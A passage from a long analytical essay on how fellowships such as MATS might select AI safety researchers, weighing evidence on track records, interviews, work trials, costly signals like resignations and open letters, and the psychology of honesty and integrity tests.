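Studies of ordinary science cover much longer careers. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, followed scientists who had published for at least two decades. They found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. A scientist who has written four of an eventual 40 papers therefore has only a 10% chance of having already written their most cited one.

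This doesn't mean that success is all luck. Sinatra and colleagues could account for the pattern with a simple model:

*c* = *Q* × *p*

Here *c* is the number of citations a paper collects in ten years, *Q* is a quality of the scientist that stays about the same throughout a career, and *p* is the luck of the particular project. A scientist with a high *Q* collects more citations for the same luck, but nobody can tell in advance which project will be lucky.

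How well a record reveals *Q* depends on its length. Suppose that, with citations on a logarithmic scale, differences between scientists account for 20% of the variation among papers and luck accounts for the rest. The average of *n* papers then has a reliability of *n*/(*n* + 4):

| Papers | Reliability of the average | Correlation with *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
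| 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

A laboratory would learn a good deal about a candidate's ability to write cited papers from a record of 20 papers, but a fellowship would learn much less about applicants with one paper each, which is usually too recent to have collected citations.

A stable *Q* also seems to conflict with the common experience that young researchers improve quickly. But the study included only scientists who stayed in research for twenty years, and it can't show how much they learned before their first paper.

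Even a perfect estimate of *Q* would measure only influence on other researchers, which in AI safety differs from usefulness because researchers disagree about which results help. Both admirers and critics of RLHF cite the papers that introduced it, and a citation count adds them together. A fashionable topic brings more collaborators and readers whether or not it reduces any risk. The lawyer whose deception test measured the wrong thing might have an excellent record, since his colleagues used the test and would have cited it. His record would be good evidence that he finishes projects and explains them well enough for others to build on, which are valuable abilities, especially in someone hired to run experiments. Nobody could tell from his record that his most influential work had made a dangerous model look safe.

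Many capable people have no public track record. At the end of the summer 2023 MATS program, 75% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in the field. People whose employers keep research confidential can't show their work, and someone moving from law or government may have spent years writing private advice for a minister.

### Judgement from a single meeting

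An experienced researcher might see promise that credentials and track records don't yet show. Lawrence Chan, who has worked at several AI safety organisations, doubts that first impressions are reliable. In *Evaluations of new AI safety researchers can be noisy*, he recalls a workshop organiser telling him in 2015 that he probably wasn't good enough at mathematics to contribute. OpenAI turned him down for internships in 2017 and 2018 without an interview.

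Chan thinks most evaluators have too little information. First-round reviewers for the AI doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, are expected to spend only about ten minutes on each application. Interviews also depend partly on luck, since a candidate may have solved a similar problem the week before or may not do well in the morning. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI rejected Scott Emmons for an internship but later had him as a PhD student. He told Chan that he doesn't shine when he has to solve problems on the spot.

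These stories come from people who eventually succeeded. They show that selectors sometimes reject capable people, but not how often, because people who were rightly rejected rarely write about it.

An anonymous senior researcher sent Chan ratings of 60 people who had been junior and already interested in AI safety when the researcher met them. Each person was scored out of ten for how promising they had seemed then and how promising they seemed now. Most scores fell between 5 and 8. On average, people's scores rose by 0.05 points, and the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. Of the two people who now looked best, one had first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average.

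The tiny average change shows only that the researcher hadn't been too generous or too harsh overall. Someone who gave all 60 people a 6.5 at the first meeting could have done equally well by that measure. Telling people apart is a matter of correlation, which the researcher didn't report. It can be estimated if both sets of scores had the same standard deviation, *s*:

*r* = 1 − 1.37² / (2*s*²)

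If the scores were spread evenly over 5, 6, 7 and 8, *s* would be 1.12 and the correlation 0.25. If enough scores fell outside that range to make *s* 1.5, the correlation would be 0.58. Across that range of correlations, the first meeting would have identified the more promising of two people between 58% and 70% of the time.

The researcher also noticed that people who had seemed most promising usually stayed level or slipped a little, while those who had seemed least promising tended to rise. This is *regression to the mean*, and it needs no change in anybody. A first impression is part real promise and part luck, such as a good day or a shared interest. The people with the highest first scores tend to have had good luck as well as promise, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next assessment. With an average score of 6.5 and a correlation of 0.25, the expected later score is

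6.5 + 0.25 × (first score − 6.5)

so someone who started at 8 would be expected to end at about 6.9, and someone who started at 5 at about 6.1.

For the same reason, the best people often come from the middle of the first list. The person who turned out best of the 60 had roughly a 28% chance of having first seemed below average if the correlation was 0.25, and about a 6% chance if it was 0.58. The researcher's two best people fit the lower correlation better, but two people are too few to establish it.

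A more serious weakness is that the researcher assigned the early scores afterwards, from memory, and had often looked up what the person had done since. Knowing how a career turned out tends to pull remembered impressions towards the outcome, which would make the first meetings look more accurate than they were. Surprising successes are also easier to remember, which could make the meetings look less accurate. Both scores are also one researcher's opinion, and someone else might have scored the same people differently. The researcher didn't take the numbers too seriously, but concluded that a single meeting was a poor way to spot great people early.

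Grant reviewers have more to read than someone at a conference, and they record their judgements before the work begins. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied more than 130,000 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations, even after controlling for the applicant's past record, so the reviewers had noticed something that the record alone didn't show.

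Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20% and found that the scores were poor at separating productive projects from unproductive ones. The two results are compatible, because a modest difference that is clear across a hundred thousand grants is little help in choosing between two good proposals. The scores are poor guides partly because reviewers disagree. When Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications, two scores for the same application were on average no closer than two scores for different applications. All 25 applications eventually won funding, so the reviewers might have agreed more if the applications had varied more in quality.

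### Work trials

Employers can learn more by working with a candidate for a few weeks. Beth Barnes, who has run such trials, told Chan that she had felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended trials. Before she led the evaluations project that became METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, one AI laboratory had declined to extend her own job and offered her a junior operations post instead.

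One reason is that Barnes cares more about how fast people improve than about how good they are when they arrive. A trial measures improvement badly, because it is the difference between two measurements and contains the errors of both. If the two are equally reliable and equally spread out, the reliability of the difference is

(reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

where the correlation is between the first measurement and the second. Suppose a manager can measure skill with a reliability of 0.8, which is generous, and that skill at the start of the trial correlates 0.6 with skill at the end. The measured improvement has a reliability of only 0.5. In a shorter trial people have less time to change places, so the correlation might be 0.7, and the reliability would fall to 0.33. The four-week trials that some of the hiring managers at AI safety organisations proposed would let them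 see more people but tell them less about who is learning fastest.

Barnes also found that people's results depended heavily on whether they worked from the office and on how much energy she put into managing them. If she gave one candidate an hour a day and another an hour a week, she couldn't tell how much of the difference between them was due to her management. Ideally, she would have tried everyone in the conditions that suited them best, but she didn't have time.

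A work trial is better evidence than a conversation because the manager sees the candidate get stuck and recover. But it takes weeks of a senior researcher's attention, which is the field's scarcest resource, and the candidate has to spend those weeks away from any other job.

### Is AI safety harder to screen for than other fields?

All of this could be true of hiring in any field, and a discussion of Berthet and Bramford's report turned into an argument about whether AI safety is special. One reader asked how anyone could recognise another Paul Christiano, a researcher known for original work on making AI systems do what people intend. Many people knew as much about machine learning as he did, and the reader couldn't say what set him apart. The reader worried that selectors would settle for what they could measure, such as technical skill or credentials.

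Another reader, probably Gleave, replied that identifying very capable people is hard, but no harder in AI safety than elsewhere. The person who replied had screened candidates in financial trading and then in AI research. This fits Gleave, who worked for the trading firm Jane Street and the hedge fund GSA Capital before starting a doctorate in AI, but other people have made the same move.

According to the reply, safety research that involves machine learning takes mostly the same skills as other machine learning work, but researchers more often have to turn a vague worry into a precise problem, and they have to be their own harshest critics. The writer thought both skills were fairly easy to judge by talking to people and reading their past work. Trading firms, by contrast, keep nearly all of their employees' work secret.

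Being able to read applicants' work is an advantage when they have some, but it takes a lot of time. Spending one hour on each of MATS's 2,203 applicants would take a full-time reader more than a year. Experts can also reach very different conclusions about the same work. Chan mentions a safety paper from Redwood Research whose first three reviewers scored it 3, 5 and 9, and several papers that one conference rejected and the next chose for its most prominent talks.

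A finished paper is also weaker evidence of self-criticism than assumed in the reply, because readers can't see checks that the author skipped, or that failed and went unmentioned. The researcher who hid the bug in her code would look like a careful critic of her own work in every paper she had published.

The comparison with trading overlooks a more important difference, which is that trading firms get better feedback on their hires. A firm can't read a candidate's old strategies, but it soon finds out whether the new ones make money. Gleave's CV lists a strategy that was profitable on data he hadn't used to design it. Profits are noisy, but over many hires a firm can learn which signs of talent to trust. An AI safety organisation may judge candidates equally well when it hires them, but it has no comparable way to find out when it was wrong, so it can repeat the same mistake for years.

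The first reader was also asking about the ability to open up a new line of work, which is rarer than competence. Another participant pointed out that the usual measures may find good researchers but miss the few who have this ability. One expert's ability to recognise such a person in conversation wouldn't give a fellowship a method it could apply to thousands of applicants.

Someone in the discussion suggested describing an unsolved problem to a candidate and asking for several original one-paragraph solutions. Selectors could then judge whether the ideas seemed promising, or check whether any matched a solution that trusted experts had proposed and the candidate had never seen. Matching would be easier to score consistently, and it would reward candidates who can independently reach the frontier of the field. But it would give no credit for ideas the experts hadn't already had, the kind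 the first reader was hoping to find.

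## Willingness to put safety first

A researcher who can open up a new line of work may use that ability to make AI safer or more powerful. Her choice depends partly on how willing she is to put safety ahead of other goals. This willingness involves believing that the risk is serious, caring about it, and making personal sacrifices to act on it. Applicants can easily claim the first two, so sacrifices are better evidence, but most applicants have never had much to give up.

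### Believing, caring and acting

People can believe in a risk without caring much about it. Suppose an investor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within twenty years. He buys shares in chip makers, because they should do well if there is no catastrophe, and gives the matter no more thought. If asked how likely a catastrophe is, he would give the same answer as many committed safety researchers.

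People can also care without acting. Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until he resigned in February 2026. In his resignation letter, as reported in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thinks researchers in the industry see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

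Outsiders can't easily tell who has failed to act. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Fortune (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and reports that he thinks Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. He has not resigned. Someone who cared more about his salary than the danger would stay, but so would someone who thought leading the research was the best way to reduce that danger. Hubinger's frankness about his employer fits the second motive better but doesn't prove he holds it.

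People also describe their beliefs differently to different audiences. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon's resignation post, in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

Finally, people can make sacrifices for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week Sharma resigned, over the company's advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Her resignation is evidence that she acts on her principles, but not that she worries about AI causing human extinction.

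### What MATS asks applicants

In summer 2026, MATS measured applicants' engagement with AI safety in three ways: the 0-to-100 score for agreement with a reference ranking of AI risks, how many kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in (such as courses and research programs), and how many years they had been involved. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports how well each measure predicted whether at least one stream would rank the applicant.

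| Measure | Applicants | AUC, all applicants | AUC, last stage (Empirical track) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference ranking | 2,199 | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.69) | 0.61 (0.56 to 0.66) |
| Kinds of past activity | 2,203 | 0.53 (0.50 to 0.55) | 0.52 (0.49 to 0.54) |
| Years of engagement | 1,235 | 0.60 (0.55 to 0.65) | 0.57 (0.51 to 0.63) |

Streams ranked 3.8% of the fifth of applicants who agreed least with the reference ranking and 15.1% of the fifth who agreed most. MATS calls the question a cheap and effective screen, but rejecting the whole bottom fifth would have excluded about 17 of the roughly 190 people the streams ranked. Rejecting a fifth of applicants at random would have excluded about 38.

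MATS's own figures suggest that the score still matters in the last stage, contrary to its claims that most of the effect comes from the earlier stages and that the score contributes little in the last one. The AUC fell only from 0.65 to 0.61, so about three-quarters of the score's advantage over guessing remained.

The count of activities was almost useless. MATS says this is because the count doesn't distinguish someone with one substantial program from someone with three superficial ones. MATS also dismisses years of engagement as a weak measure, but they did nearly as well as the ranking question among the 1,235 people with usable answers.

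Like the skill test results, these figures show whom mentors chose, not who went on to put safety first. Even if the ranking score did predict later behaviour, it could do so for several reasons. The score may partly reflect motivation, since people who worry about AI tend to read about it. It may also reflect knowledge, which an indifferent person can pick up from an introductory course, or agreement with whoever wrote the reference ranking. A biologist who has spent years preventing pandemics might, for good reasons, rank AI-designed pathogens as the greatest danger and lose points, while an applicant who looked up the expected order would lose none.

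A ranking also doesn't show how serious a person thinks the risks are. Someone who considers them all negligible can still rank them correctly and score 100.

MATS could distinguish between some of these explanations. If the score measures only knowledge, it should not predict which of several equally knowledgeable fellows stay in safety work. To find out how much conformity matters, MATS could ask applicants to defend their rankings and have experts with differing views mark the arguments, which would give the biologist a chance to do well.

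### When a sacrifice is evidence

Selectors could instead look at what people have given up. Economists call an act a *costly signal* if the sacrifice it requires makes it informative. Such an act separates committed people from everyone else only if the sacrifice is smaller for the committed, so that the expected reward outweighs it for them but not for everyone else.

Suppose a fellowship admits only people who have done three months of unpaid safety research, and a place is worth $20,000 to any applicant in experience and career prospects. Everyone who does the research gives up $24,000 in wages. A committed applicant wants the research done and values doing it at $10,000, so her net cost is $14,000. An applicant who mainly wants a good job values it at $1,000, so his net cost is $23,000. The place is worth more than her net cost but less than his, so only she does the research.

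The requirement separates the two applicants only while a place is worth between $14,000 and $23,000. If laboratories start hiring from the fellowship and a place becomes worth $30,000, both applicants will do the unpaid work. An act that was good evidence when AI safety was obscure and badly paid may therefore be poor evidence now.

Differences in wealth can reverse the result even when the reward is right. Suppose the career-minded applicant is rich enough that he feels the lost wages only a third as much as most people do. His net cost falls to $8,000 − $1,000 = $7,000, so he does the research. If the committed applicant has children and no savings, she might feel the loss twice as much, and her net cost would be $48,000 − $10,000 = $38,000. The fellowship would admit him, and she would not apply. The lawyer who left his practice to work on AI safety was committed, but he also had savings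 to live on.

This reasoning also helps explain why MATS's count of activities did so badly. Many courses take a few evenings and look good on a CV, so almost anyone who wants a place has reason to take them. MATS suggests asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed instead. Substantial work is harder to do without commitment, but it also takes skill and free time, so the answers would measure all three.

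### Resignations

A few researchers have given up far more than three months' wages. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI had been telling departing employees that they would lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

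He may have lost much less in the end. The following month, according to Quartz, OpenAI said it had never taken away vested equity (shares an employee has already earned) and never would, and that it would release most former employees from the agreements. But the relevant evidence about Kokotajlo is what he expected to lose when he refused.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is also stronger evidence of willingness to put safety first than his departure. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports his estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of powerful AI left within several months. People with those skills can find other well-paid work, so they may lose little by leaving. Kokotajlo accepted a further loss by refusing to sign, so that he would remain free to criticise the company.

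Some of his admirers suggested that funders should reward him or make up part of the loss, to encourage others to do the same. That might be a good use of money if it led to more honest criticism. But the next person to refuse would then expect to lose less money, so the refusal would be weaker evidence about them.

Coxon's case is similar but less clear-cut. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Other researchers had resigned over safety, but presumably after their shares had vested. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he gave up a possible fortune without necessarily risking hardship. His resignation post got more than 115 million views within days. An audience that large would offset some of the loss for someone who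 wanted a public career, though nothing suggests that he resigned for the attention.

How much someone forfeits also depends on company rules. OpenAI told staff in December 2025 that it was ending its own six-month wait before equity begins to vest, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). A new employee who left OpenAI after four months would probably forfeit less than Coxon did, even if she were just as committed.

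A researcher's beliefs about risk also affect how much she thinks she is giving up when she forfeits shares. Suppose the shares will be worth $1 million in ten years if AI hasn't killed everyone by then. If she sees no danger, she values them at the full $1 million. If she puts the risk at 10%, she values them at $900,000, and at 50%, only $500,000. Forfeiting them is therefore evidence of both what she believes about the risk and how much she cares about safety.

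Beliefs about what helps matter more. Of two equally committed researchers, one may leave to warn the public while the other stays to work on the problem. Suppose that 30% of a laboratory's safety staff would put safety ahead of their own interests. In a given year 5% of them resign at a heavy cost, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. (These figures are invented.) The chance that a person who resigns is committed is then

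(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.005) ≈ 0.81

The chance that a person who stays is committed is about 0.29, almost the same as before. So staying is hardly any evidence against a person, even though resigning at a personal sacrifice is strong evidence in their favour. A fellowship also can't use resignations to choose among two thousand applicants, because few of them have ever had such a job to leave.

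### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Far more people can sign a letter. In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. More than 1,200 people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement. But Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now.

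An employee risks very little by signing a statement that her own chief executive has signed. She risks more if she signs before knowing what her employer will do, or if her employer opposes the statement. Some signers evidently saw a risk. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatures are anonymous. A future employer can't use an anonymous signature to judge the person who signed.

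In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces one set of counts, in which 9.8% of staff at Anthropic signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. These percentages are approximate because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or signing may have been easier there.

Critics accused supporters of such measures of wanting regulations that would keep out competitors, or of advertising how powerful their products were. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, responds in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed the statement because he agrees with it, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He is probably right about them, but a person can sincerely agree with a mild request without being ready to give anything up for it.

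The request was deliberately mild. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the statement played down the danger, starting with its opening sentence, which mentions a "dramatically better future" and says only that it isn't guaranteed. thezvi accepts some of this criticism but thinks stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. The mild wording was sensible for influencing a government but bad for judging individuals, because people with very different views could all sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed and wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while another OpenAI employee who signed wrote that they were not in favour of stopping. Their comments distinguish them, but only 70 people on the copied list had left a comment.

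Coxon and Hubinger also signed, and six weeks later one resigned and the other stayed. If committed employees were twice as likely as others to sign, a signature would raise the chance that someone is committed from 30% to 46%. The resignation in the earlier example raised it to 81% because committed employees were ten times as likely as others to resign.

### Must a safety researcher share the mission?

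Willingness to put safety first is hard to measure, and people who have taught, mentored or participated at MATS disagree about whether selectors need to measure it. One former fellow who attended two cohorts recalls that few people in either were deeply worried about human extinction, though most participants in the later one were concerned. In a memo that MATS mentions, Chris Ackerman argues for filtering fellows more aggressively for their commitment to AI safety.

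Those who want a stricter filter point out that a fellowship has no control over its fellows after they leave. Someone it taught to run excellent experiments can take a job making models more powerful. Choosing people who care about safety is therefore its best chance to influence what they do later. Some of them also argue that motivation affects the research itself, because a person who understands how AI might cause a disaster is more likely to notice that a project won't help prevent one.

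Their opponents answer that much of the useful work doesn't require any of this. An engineer can build good software for safety researchers because she takes pride in it or enjoys the problem. One opponent thinks most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field lacks people with the skill to execute them. One mentor would rather select for a desire to understand deeply how intelligence works, and regards concern about extinction as only a rough proxy for that.

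Critics reasonably reply that someone who works out of pride or curiosity can usually find larger and better-paid problems in building more powerful AI. But this mainly concerns what she will do next. While she is employed to build a particular tool, her manager can see whether it works. The engineer in the earlier example did good by testing models until she accepted the other company's offer.

Willingness should therefore count for more when a person will choose her own problems, lead others or move on to a job that the selector can't influence. All three apply more to fellows than to an engineer hired for a defined task. During the discussion, one defender of leaving the choice to mentors conceded that mentors may think mainly about finishing the current project, and that MATS might need to balance this by looking for people who will reduce the risk in the long run.

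He also thought that MATS could select for commitment without losing much skill, because it has about 100 applicants for every place. The real figure is nearer 17, but he could still be right. Suppose MATS chooses 126 people from 2,203 by a skill test that correlates 0.3 with research performance. Before doing so, it removes the people who score lowest on a commitment test that correlates 0.3 with true willingness. If the two scores are unrelated, the people it admits will differ from the average applicant by these amounts, in standard deviations:

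| Who is eligible | Research performance | Willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.60 | 0 |
| The half with the highest commitment scores | +0.51 | +0.24 |
| The tenth with the highest commitment scores | +0.21 | +0.53 |

Removing half of the applicants lowers performance only a little and raises willingness modestly. Keeping only a tenth loses about two-thirds of the benefit of the skill test. There is therefore a good case for a moderate filter if a commitment test with a correlation of 0.3 exists, but nobody has shown that one does.

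The former fellow suggested a written exam, without internet access or AI assistance, on questions such as why a trained system might come to seek power. This would test understanding, so the investor with the chip shares could pass it without being willing to put safety first. Interviews have not clearly done better. A university group that ran an introductory fellowship on effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good, scored applicants in interviews and later rated how engaged they had become. After two years, it had found no evidence that the scores predicted engagement. However, it had mostly admitted the highest scorers, and the narrow range of scores could have hidden a modest relationship.

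MATS could run its own test with better data, since it has mission-alignment ratings from four cohorts and knows where many of its alumni work. It could check whether fellows with high ratings were more likely to stay in safety work, particularly when they had better-paid offers elsewhere. Mentors who rate a fellow highly for mission alignment tend to rate her highly for skill too, so MATS would have to compare fellows of similar skill. Otherwise it might find only that good researchers get more job offers from safety organisations.

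## Character: honesty and restraint under pressure

Turning down better-paid offers to stay in safety work shows that a fellow puts safety first, but not that she would report a result that hurt the cause. The researcher who hid the bug in her code did so because she cared as much as anyone about making AI safe. Choosing cleverer people wouldn't solve the problem either. On the available evidence, they are hardly more honest than anyone else, so selectors who want honesty have to look for it directly.

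### What makes an occasion decisive

Someone who tests dangerous systems has to be honest about results that would disappoint her employer, her funder or herself. She also needs restraint. Suppose an engineer has access to an unreleased model that can break into computer networks, and she believes the public underestimates the danger. She could prove her point by letting the model attack a real company. An engineer with restraint would instead take her argument to the people with the authority to decide.

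Interviews reveal little about honesty or restraint. The applicant knows that someone is watching, she usually loses nothing by telling the truth, and the right answers are easy to guess. Markowitz (2021) describes the hypothesis that people lie only when the truth gets in the way of their goals. If that is right, truthful answers to easy questions are almost no help in predicting whether someone will answer a hard one truthfully.

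In *Lack of Character*, the philosopher John Doris (2002) argues that behaviour is extraordinarily sensitive to circumstances. In the chapter *Character and Consistency*, he calls a situation "diagnostic" if it discourages a behaviour enough that some people show it and others don't. Being talkative at a lively party is weak evidence that someone is outgoing, since nearly everyone there is talkative. Accurately reporting a successful experiment is likewise weak evidence of honesty.

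Situations that reveal a safety researcher's character are rare and mostly private. She may work for years before she finds an error that would undo her best-known result, and she will probably be alone when she finds it. Her colleagues learn something about her character only if she reports the error; otherwise they go on thinking she is honest.

### Is character stable enough to measure?

Even a selector who could observe such occasions would need people to behave consistently from one to the next. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal while apparently unobserved. In one test, children marked their own exam papers after the researchers had secretly recorded the original answers. Hartshorne and May reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that a child's honesty in one kind of test was a poor guide to honesty in another,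 with correlations averaging a little above 0.2. But children who copied from an answer key tended to do so again on a similar test months later. The researchers concluded that honesty was a set of habits tied to particular situations and not a general trait.

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel extended this argument to personality in general. According to W. W. Norton's textbook account, *The Person-Situation Debate*, the case against traits rested on the claim that correlations between personality and behaviour, or between behaviour in two situations, seldom exceed 0.30, or 0.40 at most. Defenders of traits first replied that this estimate left out much of the evidence.

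Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, later used experiments on helping and obedience to argue that most people lack the traditional virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes the main experiments. In a 1969 experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting beside a stranger who did nothing. In one of Stanley Milgram's experiments, an authority figure told participants to give an innocent person increasingly severe electric shocks, which the participants believed were real. Despite the person's screams, 65% continued to the highest level.

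A safety researcher whose manager wants a model approved faces a much milder version of the pressure in Milgram's experiment. Neither Milgram's result nor the bystander result shows that people have no stable dispositions. Some of Milgram's participants refused to continue, and some people in the bystander experiment helped despite the passive stranger. Critics have also questioned how well a laboratory emergency represents a real one. Philpot and colleagues (2019) analysed 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. On average, though, fewer than four of about 16 bystanders did so.

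Doris accepts that people have "local traits", which show up reliably in one narrow kind of situation. A person might be honest about data but not about expenses, and only the first would matter much to a laboratory. If he is right, a test would have to resemble the situation that matters to the laboratory, since a general reputation for decency would be poor evidence of how someone would behave there.

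In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein gave the most influential reply to Mischel. He argued that a single act, like a single exam question, is an unreliable measure because moods, distractions and chance affect it. When he averaged people's behaviour over many days, the results were highly consistent, even though one day was a poor guide to another.

The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. Suppose that honesty in any two situations correlates at *r* = 0.2, close to what Hartshorne and May found. Two averages, each based on *n* different situations, then correlate at

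*R* = *n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

and an average based on *n* situations correlates with behaviour in one new situation at √(*r* × *R*).

| Situations in each average | Correlation between two averages | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

With 20 situations in each average, the averages correlate at 0.83, which is good enough for most tests. But an average still correlates at only 0.41 with a single new act, and observing more situations cannot raise that above √0.2, or about 0.45. If averages and single acts both followed a bell curve, the person with the better of two records would behave more honestly on a given new occasion about 63% of the time.

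Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, as the psychologist William Fleeson concludes in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*. Traits predict how people typically behave over long periods, but only weakly predict what someone does at a given moment.

A safety researcher makes hundreds of small decisions about honesty, such as whether to mention failed runs or the data she left out. From a good average across those decisions, a laboratory could learn a lot about how far to trust her papers as a whole. It could learn much less about whether she would copy a dangerous model for a friend, because that is a single decision.

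Even 0.41 may be too high for the decisive occasion, because the formula assumes that the new situation is as closely related to the old ones as they are to one another. A critic could object that Epstein mostly averaged behaviour over repeated days in ordinary life, which shows stability over time but not consistency between very different situations. Twenty honest lab reports may be weak evidence of what someone will do when an honest report would end her career.

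### Integrity tests

Shops, banks and warehouses have used written honesty tests, known as integrity tests, for decades. Some include direct questions about dishonesty, such as whether the applicant has ever stolen from an employer or thinks most people would. With others, employers infer honesty from answers about dependability, self-control and attitudes to rules.

In 1993 Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt combined 665 correlations from research on integrity tests, covering 576,460 data points. They estimated that the tests correlate 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, after correcting for unreliable ratings and range restriction. The tests also predicted disruptive behaviour at work, such as absenteeism and disciplinary problems, better than they predicted theft alone.

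Much of that evidence came from unpublished studies by the companies that sold the tests. In 2012 Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues set stricter standards and analysed 104 studies, about half of them by test publishers. Their correlations below are corrected for unreliable outcome measures but not for range restriction.

| Outcome | Studies included | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | All | 0.15 |
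| Job performance | By test publishers | 0.27 |
| Job performance | By others | 0.12 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | All | 0.32 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | Using employees' own reports | 0.42 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | Using other people's reports | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | Using employers' records | 0.15 |

The test publishers replied in the same journal. William Harris and colleagues pointed out that the new analysis still found a meaningful link between test scores and counterproductive behaviour, which is what employers mainly buy the tests to predict. They alleged that Van Iddekinge's team had coded some studies incorrectly. They also objected to the exclusion of laboratory experiments and of studies that followed whole branches of a company, for example by comparing losses from theft before and after a shop began testing. They rejected the suggestion that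 publishers produce biased results.

Losses measured across a branch are useful evidence because nobody has to identify the thief. But theft could fall after a shop introduces a test for other reasons, such as new managers or locks. Publishers could also plausibly get higher correlations without any bias, since they know their own tests best. The gap between 0.27 and 0.12 makes it unwise to rely on studies from only one side, although it doesn't show which explanation is right.

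The gap between 0.42 and 0.15 matters more for AI safety. When employees report their own misbehaviour, a candid person may admit to temptation on the test and to misconduct afterwards, while an accomplished liar denies both. The test would then appear to predict misconduct when it partly measures candour. Employers' records include only the people who were caught, so a correlation based on them is probably too low. The true correlation is likely to be somewhere in between. A researcher who successfully conceals a bug would appear in neither the self-reports nor the employers' records.

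### Honesty-humility

Personality psychologists have studied a related trait called honesty-humility, one of six in the widely used HEXACO model. People who score high describe themselves as sincere, fair, modest and uninterested in luxury or status.

The best evidence for the trait comes from experiments in which people can cheat in private. A participant might roll a die where no one can see it and win money by reporting a particular number. The experimenters never learn whether a given person lied, but they know how often the number should come up, so they can estimate how many people lied. Daniel Heck and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 such studies with 5,002 participants and found that the odds of cheating fell by about half for each standard deviation increase in honesty-humility (an odds ratio of 0.53). If a person with an average score had a 40% chance of cheating, someone one standard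 deviation higher would have a chance of about 26%, and someone one standard deviation lower about 56%.

That is an impressive result for a questionnaire, and the outcome is real behaviour instead of another self-report. Of the other personality traits the team examined, only agreeableness was related to cheating, and it didn't improve the prediction beyond honesty-humility.

The experiments differ from a selection process in two ways. Fellowship applicants have a reason to answer the questionnaire dishonestly, and the participants had none. The experiments also tested cheating for small sums of money, and people low in honesty-humility are, almost by definition, more interested in money. The researcher with the hidden bug wasn't greedy. She might have scored very well on modesty and fairness, reported every die roll truthfully, and still decided that the fate of a regulation mattered more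 than one honest correction.

A study closer to her situation could give researchers a dataset with a planted error that favours their hypothesis, and record who reports it. Clare_Diane, a contributor to an effective altruism forum, points out that police forces similarly test officers' integrity covertly. Officers can't be sure whether a situation is a test, so they can't limit their good behaviour to tests. Clare_Diane expects such tests to take a lot of staff time. In a laboratory, they could also damage the trust that leads people to report their mistakes voluntarily, unless everyone had agreed to the tests in advance.

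### Screening for rare dangerous people

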